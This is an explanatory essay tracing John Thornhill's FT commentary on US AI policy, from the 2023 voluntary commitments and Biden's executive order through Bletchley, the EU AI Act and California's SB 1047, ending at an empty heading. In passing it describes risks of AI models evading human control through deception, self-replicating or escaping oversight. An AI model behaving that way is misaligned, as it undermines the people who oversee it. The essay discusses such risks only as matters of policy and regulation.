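# John Thornhill on US AI policy from Biden's executive order to Trump's deregulation

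## Who is John Thornhill, and what did he want from AI policy in 2023?

John Thornhill is the innovation editor of the *Financial Times* (FT), the London business newspaper, where he writes a weekly column on technology and its effects. He also founded Sifted, an FT-backed news site about European start-ups. His writing on artificial intelligence (AI) covers a period in which American policy changed considerably. In July 2023, seven AI companies made non-binding safety pledges, known as the voluntary commitments, to the White House. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that October, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Thornhill set out what he wanted from governments in an April 2023 column, before any of these events.

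Thornhill joined the FT in 1989 and became its Moscow correspondent in 1994, according to Media Focus' *John Thornhill*, the notes to a podcast interview. Slush's *John Thornhill*, a 2025 speaker profile from the Helsinki start-up conference, also lists him as a former Asia editor, Paris bureau chief, Europe editor, news editor and deputy editor. It lists no postings in the United States. In 2016 the FT made him its first innovation editor, a job that had as much to do with finding new formats for the paper's opinion pages as with technology companies. He also wanted to change how the paper covered technology. In *The Financial Times aims to transform its comment section*, he said its technology teams had written about the industry "as a vertical", and that he meant to look across fields instead.

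The Slush profile still gives him the title. DLD's more recent *John Thornhill* calls him one of the FT's most senior journalists and the founder of Sifted, but doesn't give his post. DLD organises a Munich conference where he moderated a panel on European technology in January 2026.

Thornhill launched Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, in January 2019 with Caspar Woolley, a founder of the taxi app Hailo, because he thought the FT wrote too little about start-ups and put what it did write behind a paywall. He also complained that readers who wanted reliable news of the whole European scene could find only national media or American outlets writing "in a very Silicon Valley way", as Tobitt (2019) reported in *FT backs new website aimed at capturing younger generation of European entrepreneurs*. The FT took a 25 per cent stake at the start, and outside investors paid £4mn for a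 quarter of the company in 2021, according to Kersley (2021) in *FT-backed site for start-ups Sifted takes £4m for 25% stake*. Thornhill therefore watches American technology from Europe, and he has built a business whose readers are founders and investors. Despite these ties to start-ups, he did not favour light regulation in 2023, at least for the leading AI companies.

Thornhill had written about AI before 2023. In *Artificial intelligence*, Thornhill (2016) wrote about Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who regards AI as both the world's greatest opportunity and its greatest threat, and asked in the headline whether people could control it. In another earlier column, reprinted in the *New Zealand Herald*, Thornhill concluded that AI was too important to leave to computer scientists.

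### The April 2023 column

Thornhill (2023) opened *Keeping ultra-intelligent machines docile is the challenge of our age* with an argument the British mathematician I. J. Good made in the 1960s, which Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes at length. (The website Today in the Markets reposted Thornhill's text without his name but noted that its writer founded Sifted, and the philosopher John Tasioulas credited him with it the day after it appeared.) Good argued that a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than people can, that machine could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it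 was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Thornhill based his column on that condition. Good was more eager to see such a machine built than Thornhill's use of him suggests. According to Gizmodo, he opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early.

Good's machine is an extreme case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across virtually all intellectual tasks. Some writers also require that the system can produce new scientific knowledge. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was a frontier model but not AGI. The difference matters for policy because a regulator can examine a frontier model, whereas AGI in 2023 was something companies said they were trying to build.

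An unnamed founder of a leading AI company told Thornhill that a few conceptual breakthroughs might still be needed to build Good's machine, but that it was no longer "absolutely crazy" to expect AGI by 2030. One interested party's estimate is weak evidence for a date, but Thornhill's argument requires only that AGI be possible. He added that the companies themselves admitted to serious flaws in their products, and he quoted Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who had told CBS News that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology.

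He then turned to people who wanted to pause or ban the development of advanced AI. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, had published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced models. More than 27,000 people had signed it by the time of the column. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expected superhuman AI to kill everyone if nothing changed, and proposed strict monitoring of advanced chips and even air strikes on data centres that defied a ban. Thornhill called this sort of talk "hyperventilating" and endorsed neither the pause nor the ban.

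### The objection from present harms

The letter angered a second group of researchers, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major. They had warned for years that large language models could concentrate corporate power, deepen inequality and fill public life with unreliable text. They object to talk of AGI for reasons beyond wanting other problems addressed first.

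Part of it concerns responsibility. In the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, Gebru's research institute, the four traced the harms of AI to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. Talk of a machine escaping control shifts attention from the firm to the product. The four therefore called for transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices, all of which apply to companies that exist now.

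In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that the letter relied on questionable assumptions and set priorities that suited the supporters of the Future of Life Institute, whose major donors included Elon Musk's foundation. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. She also found it unclear what would count as "more powerful" than GPT-4, a practical difficulty for anyone writing rules for frontier models.

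Thornhill replied that policymakers have to take both sets of concerns seriously and distinguish the immediate risks from the longer-term ones. He drew on Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. Tasioulas thought the "safety crowd" and the "ethics crowd" were at war while mostly arguing about different things. In his view, the safety crowd tends to see the problem as technological and look for a technical solution. The ethics crowd sees AI as part of a wider social and economic order, so it believes a technical fix would leave most of the problems unsolved.

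This reply is sensible, and others held the same view at the time. Alondra Nelson, who had left the Biden administration that February, cited a working group that wanted urgent attention for both present harms and uncertain future hazards, as VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reported. But the reply assumes that worrying about one danger does not reduce worry about the other. Thornhill offered no evidence for this in 2023, though a later study supports him. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that people shown apocalyptic warnings stayed just as alert to present problems. Their result concerns public opinion, however, and legislatures have limited time. A committee that spends its spring on extinction risk may still have no time to consider hiring software.

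Thornhill did not address the complaint that talk of AGI flatters the companies that sell AI. His conclusion is a partial answer to it, because he used the prospect of AGI to argue for taking decisions away from those companies, which is not good publicity for them.

### What he wanted governments to do

Thornhill proposed dealing with AI's immediate harms through existing institutions. He wanted every regulator to consider how AI might affect its field, enforce the existing rules on human rights, privacy, data and competition, and think about how to update them. A competition authority, for example, would continue to police market power but also consider whether control of AI models increased it.

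This approach is fast because the agencies and their powers already exist, but it is limited by the laws a country already has. European regulators could apply a general data protection law to AI companies straight away. The United States had no general federal privacy statute in 2023, so an American regulator following the same advice had much less to enforce. Thornhill wrote for policymakers in general and did not draw this distinction.

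Thornhill wanted debate about "more radical approaches" to the longer-term risks, and he took his two examples from an essay published in the FT a week earlier, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (Hogarth, 2023). Ian Hogarth wrote as an insider who had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups and held a small stake in Anthropic, one of the companies building frontier models. Omaar, a policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, later singled out the essay's phrase "God-like AI" in a statement to US senators about doomsday fears.

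Hogarth's first proposal was for legislators to question the heads of AI laboratories under oath. He wanted the executives to say when they expected to build AGI, what security problems they had found when testing their current models, what evidence they had that they understood how these systems work, and how confident they were of achieving alignment, meaning that a system's goals match human values. Independent experts would attend and cross-examine them. Such a hearing would give governments information that only the companies had and put executives at legal risk if they lied, though it would not directly restrain anyone.

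The second proposal was an international agency to research AGI, modelled on Cern, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments jointly founded in the 1950s. Hogarth chose Cern because it showed that governments could move potentially dangerous research away from the profit motive and into an intergovernmental body. Thornhill thought this was "a smart idea" that would end the dangerous race between private companies.

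An international laboratory would end the race to build God-like AI only if companies were also banned from building it or merged into the laboratory, a detail that Thornhill left out. Otherwise, the laboratory would become one more competitor. Particle physics never had this problem, because no company hoped to make a fortune from a collider. Hogarth had seen the problem and outlined an arrangement he called "The Island", in which researchers would work on God-like AI only inside a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks, every other attempt to build it would be illegal, and nothing could be sold until its makers had proved it safe. He also supported turning the existing companies into a Cern-like organisation.

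Thornhill wrote that it was hard to imagine how governments could create such an agency quickly. His FT colleague Sarah O'Connor had been blunter on the day Hogarth's essay came out, remarking on the "almost child-like geopolitical naivety" of the solutions some AI experts were proposing. Hogarth himself admitted that the plan would take unusual political will. He thought China was unlikely to win the race, partly because of American limits on chip exports and partly because the Communist party would not tolerate a company with that much power, but that does not show that Beijing and Washington would share a laboratory.

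The doubt weakens Thornhill's case more than he acknowledged. If it was reasonable to expect AGI by 2030, and the agency would take many years to build, his programme offered little for the years in between. During those years, existing regulators would be enforcing laws not written for frontier models, and legislators would be holding hearings. He did not propose compulsory safety tests before release, a licence for training the largest models, or a national regulator with the staff to inspect them.

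### Why he would not leave it to the companies

Thornhill wrote without hedging that it was "madness" to believe that profit-driven companies alone would safeguard society's interests while they pursued AGI, however remote the possibility. He spent only a sentence on this, and the case for it has to come largely from Hogarth's essay, which he had just praised.

That case rests on incentives, and it holds even if everyone at the companies means well. The company that builds AGI first collects most of the reward, but everyone bears the loss if the system goes wrong. A company that slows down to be careful gives up its chance of the reward and does little to reduce the danger, because a rival carries on. As an investor, Hogarth found that venture capitalists rewarded racing ahead more than finding out how the systems work, and he struggled to persuade others to fund alignment at all. By his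 count, fewer than 100 people worked on alignment across the main AGI laboratories in 2021. Alignment staff made up about 2 per cent of the workforce at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and about 7 per cent at OpenAI.

Anthropic fits this argument less easily, because 42 per cent of its team worked on alignment in the same year. Hogarth, a shareholder in the company, still thought it was "locked in the same race". Many people at the leading companies told him privately that they had found no way to slow down together, and he believed they would welcome governments stepping in.

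Thornhill's use of "alone" still allows the companies a role, provided that an outsider has the power to check what they do. Three months later, seven of them made unenforceable promises at the White House.

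## What did he make of company pledges and Biden's executive order?

Seven companies signed the voluntary commitments on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot start-up Inflection. Thornhill seems not to have written a column about the commitments. His views on American policy that year come mainly from a Financial Times column of early November, after Biden had signed his executive order and Britain had gathered politicians, researchers and executives for a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. One remark in that column applies to the pledges, though he doesn't name them.

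### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight pledges. The companies would:

- test major new models for dangerous abilities and social harms, using outside experts as well as their own staff (a practice called red-teaming);
- share information about risks with governments and one another;
- guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, against theft;
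- reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
- develop watermarks or similar ways to show that a picture or recording came from AI;
- publish reports on what each major new model can do, where it fails and what risks it carries;
- give priority to research on bias, privacy and other risks to society;
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The pledges that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought this explicit focus on frontier models notable. The companies therefore promised little about the products they were already selling. The document also gave no way to measure a model's power, a gap Margaret Mitchell had found in the open letter that spring.

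The pledges had no deadlines or penalties. They also did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account, as the Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023) noted the day they were announced. The companies said only that they intended to keep the pledges until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House called the pledges a first step towards binding obligations.

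That September, the White House (2023) announced that eight more companies had signed, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well all 16 had kept their pledges. They split the pledges into 30 yes-or-no tests and searched what each company had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. The companies did worst on guarding model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of them scored zero.

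A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Companies with good security have reasons to keep the details private, and only one of the eight pledges promised public reports, so the scores can't prove that any company broke a promise. A high score also doesn't prove that the pledges changed a company's behavior. The scores show how little an outsider could find out two years later, which Wang and colleagues blame on the lack of any mechanism for monitoring the companies.

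Thornhill remarked in November that, for the moment, there were "few constraints" on how the American giants developed AI, other than "their own codes of ethics". The companies had signed their pledges more than three months earlier, and he would probably have mentioned them if he had thought they were a real check. He may have counted them among the codes of ethics, but that would also suggest he thought they did little to constrain the companies. Either way, the remark fits his April view that it was madness to rely on the companies alone.

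### How the executive order worked

An executive order lets a president direct federal agencies to use powers that Congress has already given them, but a president can't make new law alone, as GZERO Media noted after Biden signed his order. Biden needed an existing statute to put duties on private companies. He used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which presidents usually invoke in national emergencies. The Columbia Journalism Review called this an unusual step.

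*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that was good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

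A company had to tell the government about its current and planned training and how it protected that training from attack. It had to say who owned and held the model's weights and how the weights were protected. It also had to share the results of red-team tests and describe what it had done to make the model safer.

Nobody can tell before training whether a model will fit such a definition, so the order set a compute threshold as a stopgap until Commerce wrote something better. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power. A cluster counted if its machines sat in one data centre on a fast network and could in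 theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, it would reach the model threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, so the order, like the pledges, was aimed at the next generation of models.

These provisions only required companies to report. A company didn't need a licence to train or release a model, and the order set no safety standard that a model had to meet. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had written guidance on red-teaming, a company had to disclose test results only if it had run tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, or self-replication.

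Biden also gave federal agencies a long list of tasks with deadlines. NIST had 270 days to produce its red-teaming guidance and a generative AI companion to its risk-management framework. The Energy Department had the same time to plan tools for testing whether a model could help create nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The Treasury had 150 days to publish advice for banks on AI and cybersecurity. Commerce was to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

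This came close to Thornhill's April proposal that every regulator work out how AI might affect its own field. But the order left a large gap, because its definition of "agency" excluded the independent regulatory agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection body. Biden could only encourage these agencies to take part.

### The objections at the time

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued that the order stretched the Defense Production Act well beyond its scope. Earlier administrations had used the law to deal with shortages of physical goods and supply chain crises, and Mercatus considered its definition of "national defense" too narrow to support a general power over AI. The worry about precedent is fair, since a president who can regulate software under a production statute can regulate much else.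 Biden's best answer was that the order was modest. It applied to models that by definition threatened national security, and asking their makers for information is a milder use of the Act than telling a factory what to produce. Trump revoked the order before any court had settled the question.

Another complaint was that governments were acting too early. Neil Shearing of Capital Economics worried that they had become too focused on threats at the expense of the economic benefits, according to MoneyWeek's *The jury's out on the AI summit at Bletchley Park*. The order's timetable gives the complaint some support, because Commerce had to start demanding test results after 90 days, but NIST had 270 days to say how to run the tests. In July the White House had described the testing of models as "an open area of scientific inquiry". The compute threshold was also crude, because the amount of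 computation used to train a model is only loosely related to the harm it can do, and better training methods produce more capable models with the same computation. But the order told Commerce to update the threshold regularly. The complaint would have been much stronger against a licensing scheme than against a reporting duty, which would supply the information a government needs before it can decide what to regulate.

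John Naughton of *The Observer*, whom MoneyWeek also quotes, thought the industry was asking for regulation because the biggest companies wanted to protect their dominance and influence whatever rules emerged. As in other industries, lawyers, security staff and safety tests cost roughly the same whatever a company's size, so they burden small companies more. Seven of the leading companies had already promised much of what the order asked for, so it cost them little extra. And since computing gets cheaper every year, a computing threshold fixed in 2023 would in time apply to companies far smaller than Google.

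This objection is a weak criticism of the order Biden signed. A start-up that trained its models with fewer than 10^26 operations didn't have to report on them unless it worked mainly with biological data, and in 2023 very few companies could afford to train above that threshold. The order also told agencies to look at how dominant firms might use chips, cloud storage and data to disadvantage competitors. The objection is stronger as a forecast of what would happen if reporting grew into licensing and incumbents helped write the conditions. Thornhill didn't discuss it in November, although the founders who read Sifted had more reason than most to care.

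### American power

A repost of the November column has no title or date, but it refers to "Monday's" order and a declaration agreed "this week", which dates it to between about 1 and 4 November 2023. Thornhill opened with Kamala Harris, the vice-president, who had stood beside Biden at the signing and said that "when it comes to AI, America is a global leader" and that it could build a global consensus in a way no other country could. She then flew to Britain for a summit that Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, had called to put Britain at the front of the effort. Thornhill considered her remarks more honest than diplomatic. He took her to mean that the United States would remain the dominant technological power and write its own rules.

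Bloomberg News' *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) likewise described the US as an ally unwilling to cede much leadership. Sunak had said the week before the summit that Britain would set up the world's first AI safety institute. On the summit's opening day, Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, announced an American one.

Thornhill backed Harris's boast with figures. He took from the 2023 *State of AI* report the finding that the United States had produced more than 70 per cent of the most cited AI papers of the previous three years. American companies and universities made up nine of the top ten research institutions, and the tenth, London's DeepMind, had belonged to Google since 2014. Google, Meta and Microsoft together had revenues of almost $600bn in 2022 and a market value of $5tn, more than double that of the 100 largest companies listed in London.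 The revenue figure matches the companies' accounts, which show about $283bn for Google's parent, $198bn for Microsoft and $117bn for Meta.

The money these companies earned in 2022 is weaker evidence about AI than the papers are, because nearly all of it came from advertising, software and cloud computing. It does show who could pay for the next generation of models. If almost all the companies at the frontier are American, American rules apply to them directly, while a British or international body has to ask for their cooperation. This is why Thornhill prefers the order to the summit.

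He was less accurate about what the order contained. He wrote in the Financial Times that it focused on current harms such as privacy, security, discrimination and disinformation. That is a reasonable account of its opening pages and of Harris's speech in London, in which she asked whether it was not "existential" for an old man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm (Fortune, 2024). But the new duties that the order imposed on developers of frontier models concerned weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Center for AI Safety, which works on extreme risks, reported in its *AI Safety Newsletter #25* that the order specifically targeted catastrophic dangers. Thornhill therefore understated the part of the order closest to his own concerns, since he had spent much of his April column on those dangers.

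He also wrote that Harris had explained how Washington would scrutinise the big companies "far more intrusively". She had argued that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit before their customers' wellbeing and the stability of democracy, a view close to his own. The compulsory reports were a clear step up from the pledges, but the companies still wrote them about themselves, and the order provided for no inspectors to check them.

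### The order against Bletchley

Above all, Thornhill thought Biden's order would prove "far more consequential than the worthy but toothless Bletchley Declaration". MoneyWeek quoted "worthy but toothless" as his verdict on the whole summit, but he applied it only to the Declaration. He thought the British government had done a remarkable job of bringing people together, with American and Chinese officials on one stage, and that the summit had certainly succeeded in starting a global conversation about frontier models.

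He was plainly right about the Declaration, which does not oblige anyone to do anything by any date. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU recognise a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They resolve to identify the risks together, build policies that may differ by country, and support a network of safety research. They also encourage companies to be open about their plans for measuring and controlling dangerous capabilities.

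A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, was harsher and called the text a jumble of platitudes. The writer added that even the breadth of agreement was hardly new, since all 193 members of Unesco had adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. That criticism undervalues China's signature on a document about loss of control. Although the signature committed Beijing to nothing, experts cited by GZERO Media thought it a notable achievement for Sunak.

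The order's binding reporting duty was due to start in late January 2024 and ended only a year later, when Trump revoked the order. Sherwood News judged that the most significant effect of the revocation was the end of the duty to share safety tests. NIST published its companion guide on generative AI in July 2024. Commerce proposed detailed reporting rules that September but never finished them. The government did not publish the reports it received, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them changed a decision about a model.

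The American safety institute lasted longer than the order. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models, and the Trump administration kept it under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The pledges also remained in place, in that nobody withdrew them.

Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has become the most substantial result of that week. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release, a figure from the annual report of the department that runs it. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help, and testers in several of them, including the United States, use its software. In a recent evaluation, the institute found that leading open models, whose weights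 anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills.

But the institute has no legal power to demand a model, which mattered in September 2026. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them, according to reports described by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior official explained that "they're American companies". Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the testers regained access after 17 days. Harris had made the same point about American companies three years earlier, and Thornhill was right to take it seriously. By September 2026 Washington had no compulsory reporting either, because the order Trump issued that June made government review voluntary, according to Sherwood News' *White House releases watered-down executive order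 on AI*.

Thornhill's comparison therefore holds for the two documents he compared and for the year the order was in force. Over three years, the summit has had more lasting results than the order's reporting rules. He mentioned the new institutes in a couple of sentences and gave them little weight, though the Declaration didn't create them. Sunak had announced the UK's before anyone signed it.

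### Who should build AGI?

Thornhill thought the biggest question Bletchley left unanswered was whether profit-seeking companies were the best organisations to pursue AGI. He mentioned the idea of an international agency like Cern, which he had praised in April, but this time he attributed it to "some experts" and did not endorse it. He cited Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, who had told the BBC that AI was too important for Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things, and that its developers should look to the scientific method.

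Hassabis's remark doesn't show that he wanted AGI taken out of private hands. His laboratory belongs to Google, and he was objecting to the speed and style of the work. A company can slow down and test its ideas properly while still belonging to its shareholders. Whether AGI should be in private hands was still a good question, because neither government document addressed it. Biden's order left development with the companies and required them to report on it. The Declaration gave the companies a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of what they built.

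Thornhill wanted the next summit to start with this question. Governments meeting in Seoul in May 2024 secured the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Wang and colleagues class both these commitments and the White House pledges as voluntary.

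## Could AI rules become law in Washington and California, as they did in Europe?

In his November 2023 column for the Financial Times, Thornhill doubted that Biden could get Congress to turn his executive order into law, because of the partisan divide in Washington. He noted that China and the EU were meanwhile adopting "full-blown legislation of their own". A law would have been harder to undo, since a new president can cancel an order in a day but needs Congress to repeal a law. Thornhill was right about Congress, but events in California suggest that party politics explains only part of what happened.

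### Why Congress passed so little

Some Democrats and Republicans agreed more than his forecast implies. In September 2023 the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley had proposed a licensing system for companies that build advanced general-purpose models. A bipartisan group led by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, spent months hearing from executives and researchers. In May 2024 the group called for at least $32bn a year in research funding and left most of the rule-writing to committees. Neither effort produced a law on frontier models.

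Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. It puts no duties on the companies that train models. Palfrey wrote in *Holding up more voices in this big week* (September 2026) that AI bills were still pending in Congress and the states, and that governments had set very few meaningful limits.

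The partisan divide hurt Biden's order, since the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it. Voters seem less divided. In an FT column on how haste could slow AI down, published in Arabic by the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan as *التسرع يؤدي إلى إبطاء الذكاء الاصطناعي*, Thornhill (2026) cited a new Gallup poll. In the poll, 60 per cent of Americans supported regulating the industry, and only 7 per cent agreed with Trump that speed should come before safety rules. But a person can support regulation without supporting a licence, an audit or any other particular rule, and Congress has to choose one.

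Oliphant (2026), in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, also thought that new models had at times arrived so quickly that the average member of Congress probably had little idea what was going on. After January 2025, the White House stopped asking for a law. In October 2025, Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* described the administration as having no plans for federal AI rules.

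### What Europe adopted

The EU had not finished its AI Act when Thornhill wrote. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy were still asking for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on the models behind products like ChatGPT. Negotiators reached a deal that December, and EU governments gave final approval on 21 May 2024, according to CFG's *The EU AI Act*. Thornhill was right about Europe, though the rules that most concerned him were still in doubt when he wrote.

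"Full-blown legislation" describes China's rules less well. Beijing had issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, but these regulated particular services and were not one general law. *The European Union AI Act*, from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, called China's approach light-touch and business-friendly, and said it mainly signalled that the government wanted faster progress. In October 2026 AFP's *US, China, EU* still described the three powers as taking different paths.

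The AI Act began as a product safety law. It sorts uses of AI by risk, bans a few (such as social scoring), and imposes heavy obligations on "high-risk" systems, including those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. This works for software with one purpose, but a general-purpose model can both draft letters and screen job applicants, so its maker can't list all its uses in advance. In an FT article described in Cooley's *How the EU Botched Its Attempt to Regulate AI* (2025), the lawyer Patrick Van Eecke said the Commission's "fundamental error" was to treat AI as a product even though AI keeps changing.

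Legislators dealt with the problem by adding separate duties for the makers of general-purpose models. Every such company has to:

- keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request;
- tell businesses that build on the model what it can and can't do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the material used in training.

Makers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Outside estimates put GPT-4 between the two thresholds. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations as a systemic risk.

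A company whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter saw this as a shift from reacting to harms towards preventing them, but doubted whether the law was enforceable and would keep up with the technology.

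The bans began to apply in February 2025 and the rules for makers of general-purpose models on 2 August that year, as Whelan noted in *Will the EU's penchant for over-regulating stymie the AI miracle?*. For the next twelve months, the Commission could not fine these companies for breaking the rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order changes, restrict the model's availability in the European market or withdraw it, and fine its maker up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15mn, whichever is higher. Biden's order gave no American agency comparable powers over models.

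By then the Commission was trying to delay another part of the law, its rules for high-risk AI. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would move the start of those rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. EU countries had broadly approved the plan by March 2026, according to Bruegel's *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026). The law firm Burges Salmon, in *Artificial Intelligence regulation update for start-ups* (2026), saw the package as an attempt to make the Act easier to apply while keeping its risk-based design. The proposal left the main duties on general-purpose models in place.

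### Thornhill on Europe's rules

In 2023 Thornhill observed that Europe was legislating and America probably wouldn't, but he did not say that the European law was better. In August 2026, *على أوروبا إنشاء «آلة تمويل» للذكاء الاصطناعي* (Thornhill, 2026), another of his FT columns that appeared in Arabic in Al Bayan, argued that Europe needed a "funding machine" for AI.

Thornhill acknowledged that critics had often attacked Europe's complicated rules for holding back innovation. But he considered public distrust one of the biggest obstacles to the spread of AI, and thought this distrust could give Europe an opening if it balanced regulation and innovation well. He cited Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, who believes that a democratically accountable system for governing AI could help Europe leap ahead.

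Thornhill gave no evidence that the AI Act had made Europeans trust AI more, or that greater trust would bring customers to European companies, so this is more a hope than a finding. He did cite the €800bn-a-year investment gap that Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, identified in his 2024 report on European competitiveness, and a count showing that only 60 of the report's 383 recommendations had been fully carried out. He blamed business leaders and fund managers as well as politicians.

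The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also identified underfunding, divided markets and dependence on foreign infrastructure as Europe's real obstacles. It warned that deregulation would give up democratic safeguards without fixing these problems. Bruegel doubted that weakening users' rights would close the gap with America. Regulation can hardly be the main reason Europe fell behind in frontier models, because American companies had built their lead before any of the Act's duties applied.

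Founders have a more practical complaint. Sifted published a letter objecting to the Act from close to 30 start-up founders and investors, including Anton Osika, a co-founder of the software company Lovable. Julia Elf, who runs a venture with the letter's organiser, told Sifted that big companies could afford lawyers and compliance staff while start-ups might move elsewhere. Her worry is relevant to the high-risk rules, which can apply to a small company selling hiring software, but less so to the systemic-risk duties, since a company that can pay for 10^25 operations of training can also afford lawyers. Thornhill's column did not take up the letter's demand.

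### California's attempt

With Congress stalled, the most ambitious American bill on frontier models came from California, where Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. He got the idea after attending "A.I. salons" in the city, according to a *New York Times* account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill.

The bill covered a model only if it passed two tests: training had to use more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's order, and cost more than $100mn. A company that adapted a covered model came under the bill if it spent more than $10mn and enough computation on the changes. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, set out what developers would have had to do:

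- protect the model from theft and misuse;
- write a safety protocol, publish it with sensitive parts removed, and review it every year;
- be able to shut down the copies they controlled;
- assess before release whether the model could help cause a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or an attack on infrastructure, and take reasonable care to prevent it;
- hire an outside auditor every year;
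- report safety incidents to the state.

Employees who reported dangers would have had legal protection, and owners of large computing clusters would have had to check the identity of customers who might be training a covered model. These duties went well beyond the reports Biden's order required.

The bill's first version was stricter. Dean Ball, a policy writer, objected in Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024) that developers would have to guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no hazardous capability. Nobody can honestly promise that about a tool with so many uses. In August, legislators removed the perjury penalty and replaced "reasonable assurance" of safety with "reasonable care", a familiar negligence standard that requires a company to take the precautions a careful one would. They also dropped a planned state agency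 for frontier models and left enforcement to the attorney general.

These changes disappointed supporters. In *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Marcus relayed the ethicist Carissa Véliz's summary that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Kohler described a narrower change, in which most fines would depend on actual harm but the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a company. That power would have mattered most in an emergency, though a careless developer would have had less to fear in ordinary times.

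### Who supported it, and who didn't

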